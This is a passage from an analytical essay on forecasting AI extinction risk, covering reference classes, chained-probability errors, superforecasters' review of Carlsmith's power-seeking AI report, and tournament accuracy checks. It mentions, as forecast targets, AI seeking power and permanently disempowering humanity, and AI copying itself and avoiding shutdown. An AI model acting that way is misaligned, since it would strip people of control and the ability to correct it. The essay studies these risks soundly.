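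Yudkowsky replied that this choice of categories already contained most of the conclusion. We can predict that Socrates will die from drinking hemlock because other people who drank it died. We can also predict it from how the poison affects the connection between nerves and muscles, even if nobody has ever drunk hemlock. His example of an event that no earlier pattern could have predicted was the first molecule that copied itself, which led to all life on Earth. He conceded that he wouldn't have predicted it either. That concession weakens his own case too, because causal reasoning may also fail in new situations where the outside view fails.

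In the 2010 post, Yudkowsky called arguing over rival classes "reference class tennis". If he had to play, he would put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the origin of human intelligence, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on as before end up looking far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards which class AI belonged to all along. He contrasted this with a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they said they usually finished one day before. The past essays are as similar to the next one as they are to each other.

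Hanson protested in the comments that he had never tried to stop anyone from arguing. He said inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and challenged Yudkowsky to look at how well others had done with ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".

None of the four comparisons above comes close to passing the barrel test. Hanson is right that a crude count can be more accurate than a confident story, but the experiments that made the outside view famous were about essays, shopping and projects, which do pass the test.

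### What people call an outside view

Daniel Kokotajlo was once an enthusiast for the outside view, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he wanted people to stop using the phrase. He had noticed them applying it to at least seven different practices: counting past cases, extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to the majority, finding a claim too much like science fiction, and calling a claim improbable "on priors" without saying where the prior came from. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and complained that people were using the good reputation of reference classes to support the other practices.

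A reviewer answered that the broad distinction is useful, that people misuse many good words, and that it would be enough to ask speakers what they mean. Kokotajlo found this sensible but stood by his stronger version.

The skeptics' appeal to humanity's survival relies on counting past cases. Their expectation that new technology spreads slowly relies on a trend, and their distrust of people who spend their careers on doom scenarios is a correction for bias. All of these can be good reasons. But the evidence that forecasters do better when they start from base rates supports counting similar cases, and it doesn't automatically support the other two.

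### The claim that no class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that human extinction from AI has no usable reference class. When they reposted the essay more than two years later, they said the estimates had become no more rigorous.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past cases guide forecasts. Past tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss of a coin. Car insurers can choose between several sets of past drivers, and the choice might change an estimate by 20%, which is good enough for them. Political events leave more room for choice. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place AI extinction far beyond such cases. They note that people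 have tried comparing it to animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but object that none of these tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Without past cases, a forecaster could still calculate a risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because the system is purely physical. Nobody has such a theory for AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't impose burdensome policies on that basis. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI experts.

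Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. If no comparison class supports 20%, none supports 0.12% either, and a government that does nothing because the risk is "tiny" is also acting on a guess. They would answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must justify doing so. But that is a principle about legitimate government, and it doesn't help a forecaster who has to give a number.

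### Spreading belief over several classes

A forecaster who can't choose between classes can give each of them some weight. The forecast is then the weighted average of the risks they imply. Suppose that the class of species lost after humans arrived implies a 20% chance of disaster by 2100, after allowing for the differences, and that every other class implies almost none. If w is the weight on the first class, then

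w × 20% = the forecast.

A forecast of 0.12% allows a weight w of at most 0.6% on the animal comparison, and less if the other classes contribute any risk. The median superforecaster's 2022 forecast of 0.38% for extinction from AI allows at most 1.9%. A forecaster who gave the animal comparison a 10% weight would have to forecast at least 2%.

A weight of 0.6% on the comparison with animals means odds of about 165 to 1 that it is the wrong one. I doubt anyone has shown they can choose between historical analogies that reliably.

 

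In a survey after the project, Wesley, from the concerned group, similarly said that different comparison classes suggest different priors, which "should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points."

The most promising defence is to dispute the 20%. If animal extinctions took so long that the comparison implies only a 1% risk by 2100, a forecaster can give the comparison a weight of up to 12% and still arrive at 0.12%. Rejecting the comparison then no longer takes remarkable confidence. But the low forecast now comes mainly from a view about how fast AI will gain power, which the forecaster has to defend with details about AI.

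A skeptic can also object that giving this much weight to every frightening comparison would overstate the total risk. Suppose a century produces 50 warnings of doom, and a forecaster gives each one a 10% weight on a class that implies a 20% risk. Each warning then carries a 2% risk, and the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. That is too high for an ordinary century, so most warnings must deserve far less weight. Whether the AI warning does too depends on how many of the others were as well supported. If there were only five such warnings in total, the same calculation gives under 10%, which isn't absurd.

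A forecast of 0.12% is therefore hard to defend as a modest average over past patterns, because an average that gives substantial weight to the worrying pattern is much higher. Defending it requires specific reasons to think AI won't do to people what people did to other animals. The concerned group's 20% also requires specific reasons, since it either relies entirely on one comparison or gives large weight to one that implies an even higher risk.

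### Which outcome needs explaining

Participants disagreed about where to start when they turned to the details of the case. The skeptics listed the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. For example, someone has to build a far more capable AI, it has to have harmful goals, and people have to fail to stop it. Teshi, from the concerned group, called this approach "default-success". Three skeptics named this long chain of conditions as their main disagreement with the concerned group.

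Teshi and others reasoned from "default-failure", listing the things that must go right for people to survive. Wesley told Blake that very few of the many ways the future could go left humans alive. He also denied that the case for worry depended on a long chain of claims, arguing that people are trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone, seem to be making progress, and don't know how to control its goals.

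The arithmetic depends heavily on the starting point. If extinction needs six steps and each has a 40% chance, given the ones before it, the risk is

0.4^6 ≈ 0.4%.

If extinction requires six steps, each with a moderate 70% chance, the risk is 0.7^6, or 12%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each also with a 70% chance, the chance of survival is 0.7^3, or 34%, and the risk of extinction is 66%.

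Small differences at each step also compound. If six equally likely steps must all occur, the superforecasters' 0.38% implies a probability of about 40% for each step and the AI experts' 3% implies about 56%. A mild disagreement at every step could therefore produce the roughly eightfold gap between their estimates.

A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from both lists, because the chances of extinction and survival must add up to 100%. In practice, the lists differ in how they classify unforeseen futures. Forecasters using the six-step list count a future that skips a step as survival, even if everyone dies in some other way, while those using the three-condition list count a future that lacks one condition as extinction, even if people survive without it. The choice of list therefore works much like a prior, and forecasters can easily make it without noticing.

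### How multiplying steps goes wrong

In August 2015, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He divided the campaign into six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of getting through each, for a combined chance of 1.6%. Trump's win doesn't by itself prove that the estimate was bad, but Yudkowsky used the estimate as an example of what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which splitting an event into many stages makes it look less likely than it is.

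One cause is that people forget to update as they go down the list. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown strengths that should raise his chances in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to keep safe, and each of six steps towards disaster has a 10% chance if it is easy and a 70% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 40% chance on average, and a forecaster who forgets to update will multiply six of those and get 0.4%. The correct answer is almost exactly half of 0.7^6, or 5.9%, which is 14 times as high. After assuming that the first step had happened, the forecaster should have raised the chance of the second from 40% to 62.5%.

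Another cause is that a chain describes only one route to extinction. If five independent routes each had a 0.4% chance, the total would be about 2%. People may also avoid giving any single step a probability as high as 95%, even when that is warranted, and multiplying six probabilities that are each too low can produce a result that is far too low.

Lists of what must go right have the same faults. If the same competent institutions would secure all three conditions for survival, the conditions will tend to hold or fail together, and the risk could be as low as 30% instead of 66%. There may also be more than one way to survive. If meeting either of two independent sets of conditions is enough, and each has a 34% chance of being met, the risk falls to 43%.

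### Distrust of long arguments

The skeptics were also cautious because they thought long theoretical arguments about the future usually turn out wrong. Blake told Wesley that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," unless the theory has a firm basis in something like mathematics. Gus distrusted thought experiments after spending time on them at college. Even Stella and Pascal, on the concerned side, listed the poor record of theoretical arguments among the skeptics' best arguments. Pascal wrote that a story about how a catastrophe could happen is not a good basis for a probability.

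One reader of the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues suggested that the concerned group had to rely on long arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with the past must explain why it will come. Another agreed but thought this didn't help the group's case, because people who want the truth should mostly avoid positions that are hard to argue for. This reader compared the debate to academic philosophy, which is full of arguments that convince hardly anyone but their inventors, and thought that failing to persuade a group of people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against an argument. The same reader suspected the concerned group of bias, since its members would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

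This reasoning has considerable merit. An argument with ten steps, each 90% likely to be sound, has only a 35% chance of being sound throughout. Some theoretical warnings have proved correct, such as the 1974 warning about the ozone layer, but chemists could measure many of the reactions involved in a laboratory. In 2023, nobody could run a comparable test on an AI more capable than people.

Still, distrusting an argument doesn't by itself produce a low forecast. If the ten-step argument implies a 20% risk when it is sound, a 35% chance that it is sound already contributes 7 percentage points. A forecast of 0.12% would require each step to have only about a 60% chance of being sound, and the risk to be practically zero whenever the argument failed. The second condition is itself the status-quo prior. Someone who starts by assuming that failure is the default and stops trusting arguments will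 return to a high estimate, because on that view the case for survival needs the long argument.

### The superforecasters' review of Carlsmith

One study shows at which steps superforecasters disagreed with someone more worried about AI catastrophe than they were. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had written a report on the risk of AI seeking power in ways its makers didn't intend. The report divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Open Philanthropy then recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, to have them review the report and estimate the probability of each premise.

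The superforecasters first wrote reviews and gave probabilities on their own. They then discussed the questions with others on a shared platform and made final updates in May 2023. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of everyone's last forecast beside Carlsmith's own earlier estimates. The probability for each premise is conditional on the premises above it being true.

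| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that won't seek unintended power are much harder to build than versions that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
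| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, by multiplication | 5% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' estimates for the first three premises gives 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. So they thought it fairly likely that people would be able and eager to build very capable AI that was hard to make safe. Their estimates for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, about 50 times lower than Carlsmith's 25%. If their low total came from not taking AI seriously, it would be necessary to explain why their first three answers were so high.

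The superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith on the fifth premise. They gave a 5% chance that people would permanently lose control, even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. An expectation that societies recover from disasters would have its effect here. Replacing their 5% with Carlsmith's 40%, and changing nothing else, raises the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 1.7%. Accepting all of his last three answers would have raised it to 10%, twice his own figure.

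Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, since it concerns how bad it would be if AI systems permanently took power from people. He saw little reason to defer to forecasters on that. Their 40% estimate lowers the total by more than half, but it doesn't reflect any doubt that the takeover would happen. The premise also doesn't require extinction, because people could lose power and survive.

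Good Judgment asked forecasters directly about the multiple-stage fallacy, including whether their multiplied answers differed from their overall ones. The group's overall estimate was five times the product of its median answers for the six premises. Additional routes to the outcome can't explain this gap, because the overall estimate was also for all six premises being true. Some forecasters may have failed to update from one premise to the next. The product of six medians also need not equal the median overall estimate, so the gap doesn't prove that any one forecaster was inconsistent.

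The six-step format allows high estimates as well as low ones. Twelve earlier reviewers, mostly philosophers and people who work on AI risk, had filled in a very similar survey, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

One of those reviewers, the forecaster Eli Lifland, thought the format still pushed people's estimates down. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he objects that the format frames the problem as how to avoid a catastrophe, when the better question is how to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that reaches 2070 without disaster may still be in danger the year after.

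The superforecasters' answers to extra questions support this. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would exist by 2070. If it did, they put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, and the risk from AGI that arrived after 2070 would add to that. The longer period probably accounts for much of the difference from their 1%, though this time nobody asked them to go through six steps first.

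Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on such distant questions. He became somewhat more skeptical of his own view, partly because he would have felt more confident in it if their estimates had been higher. He also suspected that good forecasters are better mainly at judging how much weight to give each consideration, a skill their written reasons might not show.

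## How forecasts built on past patterns have scored

People who trust the superforecasters can argue, without defending every step of the reasoning, that the 0.38% estimate deserves some trust because forecasters who start from past cases and adjust cautiously have usually been accurate when their forecasts could be checked. The checks include questions that closed within months, questions that took 25 years to resolve, and the first questions to resolve from the 2022 tournament.

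### What an hour of training did

The best experimental evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested whether a lesson of less than an hour could make the project's volunteers more accurate. In each of four seasons between 2011 and 2015, the team randomly assigned newcomers to training or to an untrained control group. The training taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, revise in proportion to the evidence, and watch for common biases. Forecasters then chose among 100 to 150 questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date.

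The researchers used the *Brier score*, which for a yes-or-no question is essentially

(f − x)²,

where f is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The trained groups' scores were 6 to 11% better than the control groups', depending on the year. This gain is modest: if an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04, and a score 10% better is equivalent to a forecast of 81%. Still, the training was worthwhile, because it took only an hour and the trained forecasters kept their lead to the end of each season.

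In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten lessons they had used. Forecasts for which they ticked comparison classes were more accurate than their other forecasts. The researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question, so easy questions can't explain the result. But forecasters chose when to use a comparison class, and the more skilled ones may have done so more often.

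Learning about base rates may not explain the whole gain. In the experiment's first year, another group learned to imagine best and worst cases and to question their assumptions, but was not taught about base rates. Their scores improved by 11%, compared with 10% for the group that learned about base rates. Much of the benefit may come from any lesson that makes people think more carefully. The trained forecasters also returned to each question more often that year, which accounted for part of their advantage.

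Training is not the only reason superforecasters do well. Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that working in teams and grouping the best performers together also improved accuracy. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) puts the gain from selecting superforecasters at 25 to 40%, several times the gain from training. The superforecasters' record is therefore good evidence that some people forecast better than others, but weaker evidence that using base rates explains the difference.

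Short deadlines also favour the status quo. Suppose some kind of event happens once every five years on average. Over 214 days, the average length of a question in the superforecasters' six-year record, its chance of happening is

1 − e^(−0.586/5) ≈ 11%,

since 214 days is 0.586 years. A forecaster who always said "no" to such questions would be right almost nine times in ten. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, however, the same event is practically certain to happen at least once. A habit of expecting no change can therefore earn good scores on short questions and be badly wrong on long ones, unless the forecaster allows for the extra time.

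### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

Few long-range forecasts can be checked. Open Philanthropy has pointed out that old ones are often too vague to score, or depend on figures that may no longer be reliable. One exception is a set of questions that Tetlock put to 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. The last outcomes were known in 2022.

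Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two mechanical rules. One rule always predicts no change. It scores 1 for each case that changed and 0 for each that didn't, so its average Brier score equals the share of cases that changed. The other rule assigns every case a probability of change equal to the base rate, p, and its average score is p(1 − p). The researchers calculated p from what happened over the forecast period, so this rule relies on information that nobody could have had in 1988 or 1997.

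| Question | Share that changed | Base-rate rule | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

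Over 10 and 25 years, both groups beat the base-rate rule on both subjects. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat it by a wide margin. On average, they gave countries that declared within 25 years a 72% chance of doing so, and countries that didn't a 9% chance. The non-specialists' averages were 52% and 13%.

A base rate can't separate countries in this way, because it gives all of them the same 12%. One specialist wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and singled out South Asia and North Korea as exceptions. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006. The specialist started low and then adjusted for particular cases, which is close to what Tetlock and Gardner recommend. But the specialists' 72% was six times the base rate, so the study offers little support for staying near a low prior when the details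 of a case suggest a higher probability.

Specialists forecast border changes no better than non-specialists did. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the politics behind a secession is less well understood than the science behind building a bomb. Both groups slightly underestimated how often borders would change, and on average they gave the changes that did happen within 25 years only about a 40% chance. As forecasts extended further into the future, errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors about nuclear status. When the researchers extended the trend beyond their data, the border forecasts became no better than a coin toss shortly after 50 years. That projection is speculative, but a forecast made in 2022 for 2100 is 78 years ahead.

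Many people in the study also underestimated how much risk accumulates over time. A 10% risk every five years becomes a 41% risk over 25 years (1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41). Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave later figures lower than this calculation implies. The superforecasters' extinction estimates don't show this error, since they rise faster over time than a constant yearly risk would.

The study has serious limits. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, with instructions to answer zero if a risk seemed closer to 0% than to 10%. About 65% of their answers were zero, so the results can't show whether anyone can tell a 0.4% risk from a 3% one. The study also predates the term "superforecaster", so none of the participants had qualified as one. The researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, and they attribute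 the success they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

### How quiet years reward low forecasts

The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, which is more like extinction in that the record since 1945 contained no cases. The proliferation specialists gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better.

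If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average error of 0.85 on the two forecasts compared with 0.73 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues add that nobody can tell from one run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% or a tiny fraction of that. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear war is 28%, so the specialists' lower figures may reflect either better judgment or luck.

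The Brier score makes this problem worse for very rare events. If something happens in 1% of cases, a forecaster who always gives it a 0% chance scores 0.01 on average, and one who always gives the correct 1% scores 0.0099. The scores are almost the same, even though the first forecaster rules out something that happens. For catastrophic risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the *logarithmic score*, −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that occurs then receives an infinite penalty.

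Good scores over shorter periods didn't help to show whose longer-term forecasts to trust either, because the specialists and non-specialists gave almost the same chance of nuclear war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 (40% and 42%).

### The tournament's first 38 answers

The 2022 tournament allows a more direct check because the same people answered near-term questions and questions about extinction. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in September 2025, scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. These covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The tournament had 172 questions, presumably counting different dates separately.

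Overall, the superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have ranked near the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

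The results for AI were different. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading annual mathematics contest for school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

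| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. Even the experts gave the Olympiad result less than a one-in-eleven chance.

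The same caution helped the superforecasters come closer than the experts on green technology, though both groups were far too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

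In both fields, superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. The two groups tied overall, but citing either the tie or the AI misses alone as a measure of the superforecasters' judgment would be misleading.

The typical participant beat neither a rule that predicted no change nor one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or slow-moving quantities whose trends continued. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

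This is some reason to trust the superforecasters' median on extinction more than any one member's estimate. Taking a median cancels out errors in different directions, but it can't correct an error that most of the group shares, such as the one on the AI questions.

### Continuing a level or continuing a trend

A forecaster who expects things to continue as before must choose between two outside views. One assumes that the present level will continue, so that next year's score equals this year's, and the other that the rate of change will continue, so that the score rises as much next year as it did last year.

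For borders, predicting no change differs little from extending the past trend. Most borders stay put for decades and then move suddenly, so there is no steady trend to extend. Treaties are similar. A government either belongs to one or doesn't, and "no change" is usually the right forecast for any given year.

When a test score is rising fast, extending the trend gives a very different forecast from assuming no change. The best published result on MATH was about 7% when its creators released it in March 2021, and Google's Minerva model reached 50% in June 2022, just as the tournament was starting. Assuming no change gives 50%, while adding another 43 points for the next 15 months gives 93% by September 2023. An OpenAI model reached about 95% a year after that, so the trend was too fast but came much closer than the assumption of no change. Still, two results are weak evidence of a trend,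 and a cautious forecaster in 2022 had reason to wonder whether Minerva's jump was a one-off.

Forecasts that extend a past trend can fail too. Anyone who expected the price of green hydrogen to fall as solar panel prices had would have been badly wrong about 2024. Choosing which trend to extend is much like choosing a comparison class, and a forecaster can't always tell beforehand which trends will last.

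Later forecasts by the Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters show both habits. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the total capacity of the world's largest data centres. The median expert expected capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, or about 17% a year, which is within the International Energy Agency's projections. The superforecasters' median was 86 gigawatts. Neither forecast has resolved yet, but both groups expected a strong trend to continue.

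The panel was more cautious about AI's performance on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the level forecast for 2030 almost five years early. Because experts made this error, it is hard to blame underestimates of AI on superforecasters' habits alone. A quarter of the superforecasters on the panel had expected at least 60% by 2030.

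The Institute took the result as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI's progress. According to a comment below the Institute's article, the advance was smaller than it looked in percentage terms. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. The leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each, and a forecast of 14% meant solving about two. GPT-5.2 solved five. But the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so by the commenter's count the new model added only two to the total.

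Human extinction has no comparable trend to extend, because it has never happened. Forecasters can extend trends in other quantities, such as test scores or computing power, to estimate when AI will become very capable. They need a further argument to get from that estimate to the chance that everyone dies.

### From benchmark scores to extinction

The AI results favour the experts' view of AI progress. Each figure in the last column of the table above is a likelihood ratio, showing how many times more probable the experts thought an outcome was than the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. They aren't independent, because language models improved faster than most people expected, which affected all four. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is roughly between 2 and 4.

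Even the larger figure would be evidence about how fast AI improves, and the two sides disagree about extinction mainly for other reasons. In 2023, the skeptics already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental work by 2100. Raising that to 100% and changing nothing else would increase their estimate of catastrophe by only a ninth. Rosenberg and colleagues observed that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction.

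A change in when the superforecasters expected human-level AI would make a larger difference. But even if the benchmark results had convinced them that it would arrive by 2070, their earlier answers suggest they would have put the chance of extinction at about 1%, still a third of the AI experts' estimate.

A critic of the low estimates could argue that superforecasters may have underestimated AI progress because they rely too heavily on things staying as they are, and that the same habit may lower their estimates at later steps, such as whether people could permanently lose control. The benchmark misses would then reflect a fault that affects the whole forecast. This is plausible, but caution made the superforecasters' green-technology forecasts more accurate, which counts against a general fault. The critic would have to show that losing control of AI resembles progress on the MATH benchmark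 more than it resembles the price of hydrogen, and the scores can't establish that.

In the most direct test, the Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent relationship between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. An earlier result seemed to favour low estimates because the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction, but those who best predicted real events did not.

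The test could have missed a weak relationship. Even with all 169 participants, a true correlation of 0.15 would have reached the usual standard of statistical significance only about half the time. Scores based on 38 questions are also a rough measure of skill, and only some of those questions concerned AI. The result does, however, rule out a confident claim that the tournament's best forecasters were on one side.

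The probabilities are also so small that researchers would need many similar events to find out whether 0.38% or 3% is the better forecast. Suppose they had 100 independent questions on which superforecasters said 0.38% and experts said 3%. The chance that none of the events happened would be 68% if the superforecasters were right and 5% if the experts were right. With 38 such questions, the chances would be 87% and 31%, a likelihood ratio of less than 3. The 38 resolved questions weren't all of this kind, so they provide even less evidence.

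More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1.

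## Whether new evidence moves the forecasts

Strong evidence that AI is becoming dangerous should sharply raise the superforecasters' low estimates if those estimates are well calibrated, but they should stay low whatever happens if superforecasters can't respond to a new kind of danger. Under either explanation, the estimates should change little when little alarming has happened, so only evidence that is much more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one can distinguish between the two.

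### How much evidence it would take

By Bayes' rule, the odds after a piece of evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The skeptics' final median in 2023 was 0.12%, or odds of 1 to 832. The concerned group's median was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Dividing 832 by 4 gives 208, so a skeptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach the concerned group's estimate.

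A single observation could do this if it had a 50% chance of appearing in a world heading for catastrophe and a 0.24% chance in any other. Eight independent observations, each twice as probable in the dangerous world, would also be enough, because their likelihood ratios multiply (2^8 = 256). If the concerned group accepted the same evidence, its estimate would rise from 20% to 98%.

A consistent forecaster with a very low estimate can't expect new evidence to raise it far. Today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.12% can therefore give at most a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%, because 0.6% of 20% is 0.12%. The median superforecaster of 2022, at 0.38%, could give at most a 7.6% chance of reaching 5%. Forecasters who are right to be at 0.12% will usually keep their estimates about the same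 or lower them gradually, which makes them hard to distinguish from stubborn forecasters.

### What the skeptics expected to change their minds

A better test is to ask people in advance what would change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues did this in 2023 with *conditional forecasts*. Participants estimated how likely an event was by 2030, and how high they would put the risk of existential catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. They spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others.

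The question that did most to bring the two sides together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could work out how to copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance. Their estimate of existential catastrophe would be 1.0% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't, which implies a starting estimate of

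0.01 × 1.0% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.109%.

The finding would therefore change the odds from 1:916 to 1:99, a likelihood ratio of about 9. Two independent findings of that strength would raise a forecaster's estimate from 0.12% to about 9%, and a third would raise it to 47%. A forecaster who answers this way has a low prior but can still respond to evidence.

The same numbers also show how little warning the skeptics expected. The chance of the finding in a world where AI does cause a catastrophe by 2100 is

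0.01 × 0.01 / 0.00109 ≈ 9%.

So in roughly nine out of ten futures that end in catastrophe, evaluators would not have made the finding by 2030. That makes sense if the danger is many decades away, but it also means a skeptic would learn almost nothing from a clean result in 2030. These calculations are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

Some other events would have moved the median skeptic, who started at 0.1%, by similar amounts.

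| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk of existential catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| AI, acting on its own, changes or heavily influences a democratic election | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Companies' yearly investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 5% | 0.05% |

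The skeptics' probabilities for the three alarming events add up to only 1.6%. If one of the events happened, the skeptics would have a second reason to raise their estimates, because the view of AI behind such a low probability would look less reliable.

Not every skeptic would have moved this much. Blake gave the evaluators' finding a 15% chance, but would have put the risk at 0.22% with the finding and 0.196% without it, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. James pointed out that the systems might only barely have the three abilities, that being able to do something in the wild is different from doing it, and that the finding would probably lead people to improve safeguards.

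One skeptic's estimate was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. The superforecasters' 2022 median for extinction by natural disasters other than disease was more than 40,000 times higher, even though humanity has a long record of surviving such disasters. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the skeptic's estimate to about one in 110 million, and reaching even 1% would require a ratio of about ten million. It is hard to think of evidence that strong arriving before the catastrophe itself, so the criticism that nothing could change an estimate this low seems fair.

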